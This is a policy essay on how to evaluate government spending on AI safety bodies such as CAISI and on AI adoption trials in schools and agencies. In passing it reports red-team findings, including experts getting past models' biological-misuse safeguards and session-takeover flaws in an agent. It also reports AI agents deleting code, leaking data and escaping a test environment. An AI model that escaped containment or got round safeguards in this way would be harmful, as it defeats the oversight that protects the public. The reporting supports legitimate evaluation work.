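An auditor who finds that $20 million of an agency's AI announcement was new money still has to determine what the money achieved. This is especially hard for AI safety because governments spend much of the money to prevent disasters that have never happened. If five years pass without anyone using AI to make a biological weapon, a testing body may have prevented an attack or made no difference. Counterterrorism agencies had the same difficulty, but they could at least have measured whether their equipment detected bombs. AI testing bodies also produce intermediate results, some of which outsiders can check.

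### From money to less harm

Public spending on AI safety protects people only if several steps succeed. A government pays for staff and access to computers and models. The staff run tests or do research. A company or government then changes a decision because of what they found, for example by delaying a release, fixing a safeguard or writing a rule. Finally, that change has to prevent some harm.

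| Step | What an auditor can measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Obligations, compared with last year's spending on the same work | Whether the agency could hire the right people |
| Staff and access | Technical staff in post, and which models they can test, how early and how deeply | Whether their tests are any good |
| Tests and research | Flaws found, and whether other teams get the same results | Whether anyone acts on them |
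| Changed decision | Dated records of the finding and the change | Whether the company would have made the change anyway |
| Less harm | Rates of common incidents, and how long experts need to get past a safeguard | The effect on rare disasters |

Public spending on AI safety can be judged only if the programme names the harm it is supposed to reduce. The phrase "AI safety" has at least four meanings in different communities, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026). A chatbot that gives bad medical advice and an agent that breaks out of its test environment are both safety problems, but a programme that reduces one may do nothing about the other.

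The effect of safety spending on harm is easiest to measure for frequent accidents. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects many of these as companies connect AI agents to already complicated systems. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee how failures will interact. AI agents have already deleted a company's code and leaked sensitive data. Jackson and a colleague at RAND, a research organisation, had earlier described plausible incidents costing millions to billions of dollars.

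An experiment on airport security would have taken centuries because attacks were so rare. By the same rough calculation, a trial of a safeguard for AI agents would also need about 65 incidents, but it would take only about 15 months if the participating organisations had one incident a week. The trial would not show whether the safeguard made a catastrophe less likely, because a measure that stops agents from deleting databases may do little to stop someone from designing a virus.

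Governments still depend mostly on expert judgment to assess measures against catastrophes. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) called the effectiveness of existing measures uncertain and surveyed 24 American experts about it over several rounds. This is a sensible way to choose between measures when there are no data, but agreement among 24 people is not evidence that a measure works.

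### The British and American testing bodies

The UK started its AI safety institute in 2023 with £100 million (about $125 million), according to *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal. Its American counterpart, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The British institute has said it employs more than 100 technical staff. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so CAISI's $10 million would pay for fewer than 30, even if it spent nothing on computing.

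The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute have both tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, under voluntary agreements. In 2025 CAISI also published a comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with American ones, which found DeepSeek's much easier to misuse. The British institute gives away its testing software, and in December 2025 it summarised two years of results from more than 30 models.

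One of those results comes closer than most to measuring harm. Experts at the British institute timed how long they took to find a reliable way past a model's safeguards against biological misuse. For two models released six months apart, the time rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. That might well deter an amateur but would not stop a determined group, and the experts got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The companies built the stronger safeguards, so the institute can claim only part of the credit.

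The best evidence that government testing changes decisions comes from the companies. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws with another technique to take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It also credited the British institute with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards, several of which led to changes. Anthropic reported that it restructured its safeguards because government testers had found a way past them.

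These cases show that a small public team can find flaws that well-funded companies have missed. But the companies chose which cases to publish, and both companies benefit from looking cooperative. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a finding delayed a release, whether a company ignored a warning, or how soon the company's own testers would have found the same flaw. FAS cites a case in which Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 after tests could not rule out that it would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic was acting under its own policy, so this is weak evidence for public spending on tests.

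A company and a government could estimate what public testing adds by having their own teams search the same model for flaws separately. Suppose the company's team finds 20 flaws and the government's finds 15, with 10 found by both. The government has then added five. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both teams missed. The company found 10 of the government's 15 flaws, or two-thirds, so its 20 are probably about two-thirds of all the flaws, for a total of 30. Together the teams found 25, so they missed about five. The number missed is probably higher, because the flaws that both teams find tend to be the easy ones.

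CAISI's record has become harder to check since then. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST took over as acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By late October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although most proposals for expanding it use the old name.

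Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Supporters reply that the tiny centre would gain prominence and perhaps money, and they may be right that its findings would reach decision-makers sooner. But if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether its findings influence political decisions or have been changed for political reasons.

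Some secrecy is necessary because people could use a full report on a flaw to exploit it. The centre could still publish the date of each test, the model, the kind of flaw and whether the company fixed it. Car safety regulators publish their crash test results, as the Associated Press pointed out, and buyers and manufacturers both use them.

### What a safety benchmark measures

CAISI's clearest public product of late 2026 is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. It appeared 20 months after CAISI and Scale announced their partnership. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested roughly 30 models on it. The models answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best got about 67 percent right.

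It is unclear whether a high score on DualChem is good or bad. The questions are dual-use, so a model that answers them more accurately is more helpful both to someone making a useful material and to someone making a dangerous one.

Another DualChem result is more informative about safety. Models often recognised that a question had a dangerous use and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A company could act on that finding, and a later test could show whether it had.

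Answering questions is only part of making a weapon. Scale wants to measure "uplift", the help a model gives a novice beyond what the person already knows. The direct way to measure this is to give some novices a model and others only ordinary reference material, then compare how far they get with a harmless task of similar difficulty. Such trials cost more than a list of questions, but they would be a good use of public money.

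Scale keeps the questions secret because models trained on a test's questions do better on it. The precaution is sensible, but it stops outside scientists from checking the questions, and Scale has an interest in the result. Its policy chief told FedScoop that the company could build such tests "over and over again" in other fields. The British institute could check a sample of the questions confidentially.

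In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. More capable models scored higher on many of the safety benchmarks, but a test of knowledge useful for making weapons rated them as more dangerous. Ren and colleagues concluded that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, and that safety research should aim for improvements that don't come from greater capability alone.

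An improvement can make an AI system both more capable and safer, as when a self-driving car gets better at seeing pedestrians. This overlap matters for public budgets because companies already have strong reasons to pay for capability. If a safety score would have risen anyway, a grant to raise it adds little.

Research often serves both safety and commercial purposes. Training models on human feedback began partly as a way to make them do what people wanted, and it also helped turn them into popular products. FAS's *Trust Issues* estimated that about 6 percent of the National Science Foundation's AI funding went to robustness, which means keeping a system working under unusual or hostile conditions. Interpretability, the study of how models reach their answers, and fairness each got about 2 percent. A budget office could count all of this as safety spending, although a company selling AI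 to factories would also want much of the robustness work.

The overlap is largest in a proposal from the New Lines Institute (2026) for the government to coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years into "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine machine learning with explicit rules. The institute argues that today's most versatile models are not reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. Its plan would average $300 million a year, more than ten times the administration's latest budget request for CAISI. If the research succeeds, each use of AI in a hospital should become safer, but hospitals would also use AI for more things. The total number of accidents could rise even if the rate per use fell, so an evaluation would need to measure both.

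### Plans to expand CAISI

IFP's $84 million plan is the most carefully costed. It budgets $24.6 million a year for building tests and standards, $13.7 million for monitoring models and running the tests, $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry, and $3.5 million for bringing experts into government. The remaining $32 million or so would cover support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing. At IFP's cost per employee, roughly 150 people would work on the four main tasks.

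IFP seems optimistic about how long tests will last. It expects them to run for many years before they need major updates, so that engineers could move on to other work. But models improve quickly, and a test that every model passes no longer distinguishes between them. If the centre had to replace its tests every year or two, $84 million would probably be too little.

IFP suggests that NIST could shift funds from its main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion, and notes that CAISI's work overlaps with that of NIST's information technology laboratory. Moving the laboratory's AI researchers to CAISI would make the safety budget look larger without adding much safety work. The current $15 million already includes some mixed-purpose money, half of a $10 million loan that the government made partly to help agencies adopt AI securely.

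IFP also suggests ways to bring in expertise at short notice: other agencies could lend staff to CAISI or pay it for tests, and universities could send researchers on temporary assignments. IFP regards these as stopgaps, but a reserve of experts might suit rare, urgent emergencies. The reserve could also deteriorate unnoticed, as the spare ventilators did before COVID-19. An unannounced drill would show how many experts were available within two days and whether they could get access to the model they were meant to test. Access may be harder to arrange than staff, as the federal cybersecurity agency's wait for Claude Mythos suggests.

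FAS proposes a larger body, CAISI+, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. If it had full running costs from the start, the five-year total would be $490 million to $1.05 billion, compared with $420 million for IFP's plan.

The FAS proposal includes a computing facility secure enough to keep out a foreign government's best hackers. Some tests require a copy of an AI model, and companies are unlikely to hand one over if someone could steal it. The facility would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its models in 2024. FAS acknowledges that storing the models creates a risk of theft, so poor security could lead to the kind of harm the facility is meant to prevent.

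FAS has also thought more about how findings would affect decisions. The director could warn the president directly, and the White House would study whether the centre needs legal powers to demand information after an incident. In a later report, IFP likewise asks Congress to let CAISI advise senior officials and AI companies directly. These powers might help more than extra staff would, because a company can currently end a voluntary agreement when the tests become inconvenient.

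FAS proposes a five-year authorisation with milestones, a GAO review after three years and a National Academies study of the centre's scientific rigour. This is better than anything Congress required of the early homeland security grants. But GAO could only count reports and staff unless the centre kept dated records of what it found and what companies did next. Congress could also make funding conditional, as it did for the radiation monitors, by withholding money for the secure facility until the main developers agreed in writing to let the centre test their models there.

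FAS hoped to have the full body running by early 2027. As of November 2026, the centre had about $10 million a year in funding and no permanent director.

### Genesis as a response to the Hugging Face breach

Suresh Garimella cited the breach in his Washington Examiner article as a reason to fund Genesis. He advises the Department of Energy on the programme, and his university could benefit from it. He thought the department could show how to build AI responsibly because it has decades of experience running secure facilities.

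He wanted at least $3 billion a year from fiscal 2028 but named no sum for safety. His examples of what AI research can achieve were protein structures and cancer treatment. These are good reasons to fund science, but neither involves controlling AI agents.

The OpenAI agents were running in OpenAI's own test environment. For Genesis to prevent a similar breach, the department would have to develop better containment methods and OpenAI would have to adopt them. That could happen, since national laboratories know a lot about protecting dangerous things, but Garimella identified no project aimed at containment. If Congress accepts his argument, it could reserve a fixed share of the money for containment work. Even 1 percent of $3 billion would be $30 million, more than the administration requested for all of CAISI.

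NIST joined Genesis in August and is running two of the programme's projects through its own centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). The critical infrastructure work could well produce safety research. Some of the programme's money may come at the expense of other science. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the White House expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027.

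### Break-even estimates

Some economists argue that governments should spend far more on AI safety than any of these plans would cost. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its yearly output in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 5 percent of output per person.

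That figure is the value of removing the whole risk. If spending 5 percent of output removed only a tenth of the risk, the benefits would cover a tenth of the cost. The comparison with COVID-19 has a similar weakness, because people could see the disease spreading and knew that staying at home would slow it.

Other researchers have used break-even analysis, which Mueller and Stewart applied to counterterrorism, to avoid guessing how well the spending works. An October 2025 RAND report examines what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. According to Society Speaks (2026), a public discussion site, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* applies the method to national research spending under a range of assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

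At $10 million per life for 340 million Americans, a 1 percent risk of everyone dying within 20 years is an expected loss of $1.7 trillion a year. The table shows how much of the risk the budget of each plan above would have to remove to pay for itself, for three estimates of that risk.

| Yearly budget | Risk of 1 in 100 | Risk of 1 in 10,000 | Risk of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI today, $10 million | 0.0006% | 0.06% | 6% |
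| IFP's plan, $84 million | 0.005% | 0.5% | 49% |
| Garimella's Genesis request, $3 billion | 0.18% | 18% | More than all of it |

For someone who believes the risk is 1 percent, every row passes easily, even a science programme with no stated safety budget, so the result is very little help in choosing a plan. The nuclear argument for homeland security spending had the same flaw. The table also leaves out the scientific benefits of Genesis, which should count in its favour.

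Break-even analysis also assumes that spending can only reduce the risk. Research that makes AI more capable might increase it, and so might a testing body that gives false reassurance. In those cases, even a very high estimate of the danger would not justify the spending on safety grounds. Evidence about the spending's effects, such as whether testers find real flaws and companies fix them, is therefore more useful than a better estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

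For more ordinary accidents, the sums are small enough to check. IFP's version of CAISI would pay for itself if it prevented $84 million of damage a year, which is less than the damage from one incident in the middle of the range Jackson describes. If companies had to report serious incidents and their costs, Congress could judge within a few years whether the centre was likely to be preventing that much damage.

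## Judging public spending on AI adoption

Governments mostly adopt AI to improve everyday activities, such as lessons, benefit decisions and office paperwork, so its effects are much easier to test than those of protection against rare disasters. Suppose an agency wants to know whether an AI assistant cuts the time caseworkers spend on a benefit claim by 5 percent. If the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is half the average time, the agency would need to compare about 1,600 claims decided with the assistant and 1,600 decided without it. It would need more if it gave the assistant to only some caseworkers, because caseworkers work at different speeds. Even so, a busy agency could have an answer within months, while the airport experiment would have taken centuries.

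Such a trial would probably miss rare harms, like an AI agent leaking claimants' records, so the agency still has to rely on security tests for those.

### Why counting users is not enough

Agencies often report licences, users or "use cases" instead of results. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) notes that US civilian agencies more than doubled the number of AI use cases they disclosed between 2023 and 2024. But a chatbot that a few people tried and a system that helps decide a million claims can each count as one use case.

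Counting users is only slightly better. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on a trial of an AI tutor in Tennessee schools, where 96 percent of students messaged the tutor at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of the days they practised. LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions with an AI tutoring programme, but used it for about two minutes a week in one school district and five in another.

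Even heavy use doesn't show that a tool works. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 Arizona students whose teachers could assign problems on a maths site with an AI tutor. Students who solved at least two problems a week did better on the year-end test than similar students who used the site less, but the heavier users may have been more motivated. Ruling that out requires choosing at random who gets the tool.

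### AI tutors: a gain, little use and a loss

Three randomised trials published in 2026 tested what a budget would call AI tutoring, with very different results.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms at 12 schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classrooms to use Google's Gemini tutor in two of their four weekly maths periods. Teachers planned the lessons, students worked in pairs on shared devices, and the class then discussed what it had learned. After eight weeks, students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than those in the other classrooms, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile.

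Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis in advance and hired an outside company to write and run the exams. The gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. The other classes kept to their usual lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the devices or from working in pairs. Google and Fab AI equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. That sounds large because students in poorer countries typically progress by only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year on these figures.

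Oreopoulos and Low ran their trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In each school they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, a maths practice site, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during daily remedial sessions. The other grades continued with a mix of teaching and other software. Khan Academy and the tutor together raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier research would predict from the same amount of practice without AI. Students rarely asked the tutor for help. The median student messaged it in only 17 percent of the practice sessions in which they got something wrong.

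At about $15 per student a year, the Tennessee programme may still be good value. Human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student. The low price is mainly an argument for practice software, though, because the trial could not separate the tutor's effect from that of the practice. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasised a larger figure, 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. That figure suits a school that can keep students in the sessions all year. A district deciding whether to buy the programme should use the smaller one, because some students will leave.

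Before giving an AI study assistant to all 40,000 students, the University of Maryland's provost asked Jing Liu, an education researcher there, to test it, according to Barshay. For *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their course sites in autumn 2025. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections where students had the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Students with the assistant also took part less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

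The drop in grades is hard to believe. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15 percent of students with access used the assistant, and about 40 percent of those had a single session. If the whole loss had come from everyone who used the assistant, each would have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations, roughly from the middle of the class to the bottom 1 percent. The assistant could have affected other students if instructors changed how they taught. But with only 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could also explain much of the difference. Across all the courses, the estimated loss was smaller and was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

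The university was still right to run the trial before the rollout, because it learned that most students would ignore the assistant and that instructors seldom changed the default settings. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying it.

A fourth trial, published in November and covering 7,200 students, suggests that teachers' involvement matters more than access. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed tools for their own classes, such as exam practice, role-play with simulated clients, and coaches that ask students questions. Classes with the tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on exams taken without AI than classes that had to wait a term for them. The instructors had technical help from the researchers,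 so a university that simply ordered every lecturer to use AI would probably gain less.

| Trial | How students got the AI | How much they used it | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Teachers built half of their maths lessons around it | 69% reached the requested 12 hours | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | A chat window beside practice problems | The median student messaged it on a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 a year, including the effect of practice |
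| University of Maryland | An optional assistant on the course site | About 15% ever used it | −0.37 in sections of the same course |
| 19 universities | Instructors designed tools for their own classes | Uneven, according to about half of the instructors | +0.32 |

The two clear gains came where teachers had planned how students would use the AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that offers weaker evidence of the same pattern. Its most encouraging results came when students used the tutor in a routine that required them to master one type of problem before moving on. A budget line for AI tutors would not show whether a programme pays for this kind of planning.

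The average can also hide differences in who benefits. In Sierra Leone, stronger students gained more. A student who started one standard deviation below average gained only an estimated 0.06 standard deviations, about the same as the remedial students in Tennessee. A government that buys tutors to help struggling students should check the results for those students separately.

### Programmers' activity and finished software

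Many offices have no measure of output comparable to school exams and count activity instead. The gap between activity and output can be very large. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who adopted AI tools with one who had been similarly active a year earlier.

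Programmers using the full range of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They recorded 180 percent more code changes, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. In four large app marketplaces, people did not use newly launched apps any more than before, even though most of the marketplaces had more of them.

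Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrank because people still had to review the code and decide what to release. Much government work has similar bottlenecks. If a benefit claim takes 40 minutes to read and 60 minutes to check and decide, an AI that does all the reading instantly lets a caseworker finish at most 67 percent more claims. An agency that counted AI summaries instead of finished claims would see a much bigger increase.

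The programmers chose whether to adopt AI, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. It also leaves out software that organisations write for internal use, which includes much of what governments need. A 30 percent rise in releases would be an excellent result for most government IT departments, but a department that had planned for a 180 percent rise would be badly over budget.

### Office assistants in the British government

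The UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) gave 20,000 staff in 12 organisations licences for Copilot, an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Users estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. Microsoft called this a "significant productivity boost" when scaled across the public workforce, but the experiment had no formal comparison group to check the estimates against.

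The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) did better by surveying 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without licences. After adjusting for people's jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The estimate could still be too high, because users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and both groups estimated their own times. Nobody had recorded how long the tasks took before the trial.

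For the 3,549 staff with licences, saving 19 minutes a day adds up to the working time of about 150 full-time employees. A saving that large should be visible, perhaps in shorter backlogs or less overtime. Users said they had spent the saved time on more valuable work, such as project delivery, so the department could check whether their projects finished sooner.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) also counted time that Copilot wasted. Staff kept a diary for a week. If someone spent 20 minutes on a task they thought would have taken 30 without Copilot, the department counted 10 minutes as saved. If they did not use the result, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted all 20 minutes as lost. By this measure, Copilot saved a little time on most tasks but lost time on scheduling meetings and making images. The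 department found no evidence that the savings had improved productivity, although 72 percent of respondents were satisfied.

This is weak evidence that productivity stayed the same. Only 32 percent of participants returned a diary, and the department interviewed just six colleagues without Copilot. Counting every extra task as lost time is also harsh, since notes from a meeting nobody would otherwise have summarised may be useful.

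The department came close to running a proper trial. It gave about 300 of its 1,000 licences to randomly chosen staff. If it had also randomly chosen a group to work without Copilot and measured the same work in both groups, it could have separated Copilot's effect from the enthusiasm of volunteers.

Satisfaction is a poor substitute for such a test. In the trial at 19 universities, 16 students said that AI had improved their course for every one who said it had made the course worse. Yet in ordinary course evaluations, students rated the classes with AI no higher than the classes without it.

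Britain's tax authority and its benefits department both joined the wider Copilot experiment, but the experiment measured office tasks, so we can learn little from it about handling tax returns or benefit claims. The Department for Work and Pensions gave no trial licences to staff in Jobcentres, where people go for benefits and help finding work. A trial there could randomly assign claims to be handled with or without Copilot, then record the days to a decision and the share of decisions reversed on appeal. It would need both measures because a caseworker who trusts a faulty summary may decide quickly but cause an appeal months later. Similarly, a hospital testing AI for medical notes would need to measure errors as well as doctors' time.

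### What to own when prices fall

Even a successful trial may be a poor guide to the price or quality of AI two years later. Vaintrob notes that models keep improving while the cost of running them falls steeply.

Suppose the price of a given quality of AI fell tenfold a year. AI that costs an agency $1 million this year would then cost $100,000 next year and $10,000 the year after. A three-year contract at today's price would cost $3 million, compared with about $1.1 million for buying the same quality each year. Few agencies will save that much, because they will want better models and use them more. They also have to pay for security, staff and connections to old databases, and these don't get cheaper nearly as fast.

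When prices are falling, short contracts or payment by use make more sense, but only if the agency can replace a supplier quickly. A one-year contract is little help to an agency that takes two years to award the next one. Such an agency could instead approve several suppliers under one long agreement and place short orders with whichever does best.

Models also change during a contract. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced the model after six weeks of a nine-week trial, and the lessons continued. The Maryland assistant ran on GPT-4o, which newer models had outperformed long before the results came out. An agency therefore has little reason to pay extra to own a particular model.

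GAO found that agencies often buy AI as a service, with the vendor supplying results on an ongoing basis. When such a contract ends, the agency may be left with nothing unless it has secured the right to keep and share the valuable data: its records, the AI's outputs and any corrections staff made. FEMA's trouble sharing damage assessments shows why an agency should settle these rights before signing.

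Agencies should also own a test set, a collection of real tasks with answers that experts have checked. A benefits agency might use 1,000 past claims, remove personal details and withhold the answers from vendors. Whenever a vendor offered a new model, staff could run it on the same claims and compare its mistakes with those of the old one. Like the radios bought after 2001, the test set would need upkeep, because the correct answers can change when benefit rules do.

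Trained staff are useful with any model. The teachers in Sierra Leone had only five or six hours of training, but it covered planning and leading lessons with AI, which should remain useful when the software changes. At the Department for Work and Pensions, most users taught themselves, and many wanted training better suited to their jobs.

### The case against waiting

Vaintrob, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues that governments are adopting AI too slowly. If companies and other powerful groups use much better AI than the government does, officials may be unable to regulate them or respond to an emergency caused by AI. An agency that has avoided AI for years may also have to adopt it during a crisis, with little time for testing and nobody who knows how to run it. Similarly, TSA paid heavily for hiring airport screeners in a rush with almost no contracting staff.

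Some of Vaintrob's other evidence is weaker. Private job listings are four times more likely than public ones to involve AI, which suggests that the government is behind but not that this has made its services worse. Buying chatbots for office staff may also do little to prepare an agency for an emergency. Vaintrob's argument is strongest for agencies that would have to respond to an emergency, and for skills that take years to build.

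Vaintrob warns that hasty adoption could make systems unsafe or give outsiders influence over government decisions, and does not recommend buying as fast as possible. Vaintrob's proposals include hiring technical experts, simplifying procurement, testing AI before it is used in high-stakes work, and preparing emergency teams that could join the government at short notice. Vaintrob also warns that agencies will drop burdensome safeguards in a crisis. They would probably drop burdensome evaluations too, so a test has to be simple enough that agencies will still run it during a rushed rollout.

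Testing can waste staff time by delaying a useful tool. If Copilot does save each person 19 minutes a day, making 10,000 people wait eight weeks for it wastes about 127,000 hours, or a year's work by roughly 75 people. But agencies can rarely install a tool and train everyone at once. If half the staff would have to wait anyway, choosing at random who goes first adds almost no delay.

### A fast rollout with a built-in test

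Li and colleagues did this by giving the comparison classes their AI tools one term later. A benefits agency with 60 offices could do the same by randomly choosing 30 to start at once and 30 to start twelve weeks later, then comparing how quickly and accurately the two groups decided claims. It could take most of the figures from records it already keeps.

Before starting, the agency should publish the result that would justify expanding, such as 10 percent more claims decided with no rise in errors. It could then release the money for the second 30 offices only if the first 30 meet that standard. Congress's rule for the radiation monitors was weaker because it left DHS to define success later.

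Sixty offices might not give a clear answer, since even 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone left wide uncertainty. If the result was promising but unclear, the agency could add ten offices at a time, again chosen at random, and keep comparing. This would also help it learn about effects that take longer to appear. In Tennessee the gains came mostly in the second year, when students practised more, so a twelve-week trial could have led the district to give up too soon.

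A real emergency may leave no time for a comparison group. If an agency needs AI immediately to find weaknesses in its computer systems, it can run the new tool everywhere alongside the old ones and record what each finds. Staff could also plant a few known flaws, as TSA's testers did with fake bombs, and within days estimate how many the AI misses.
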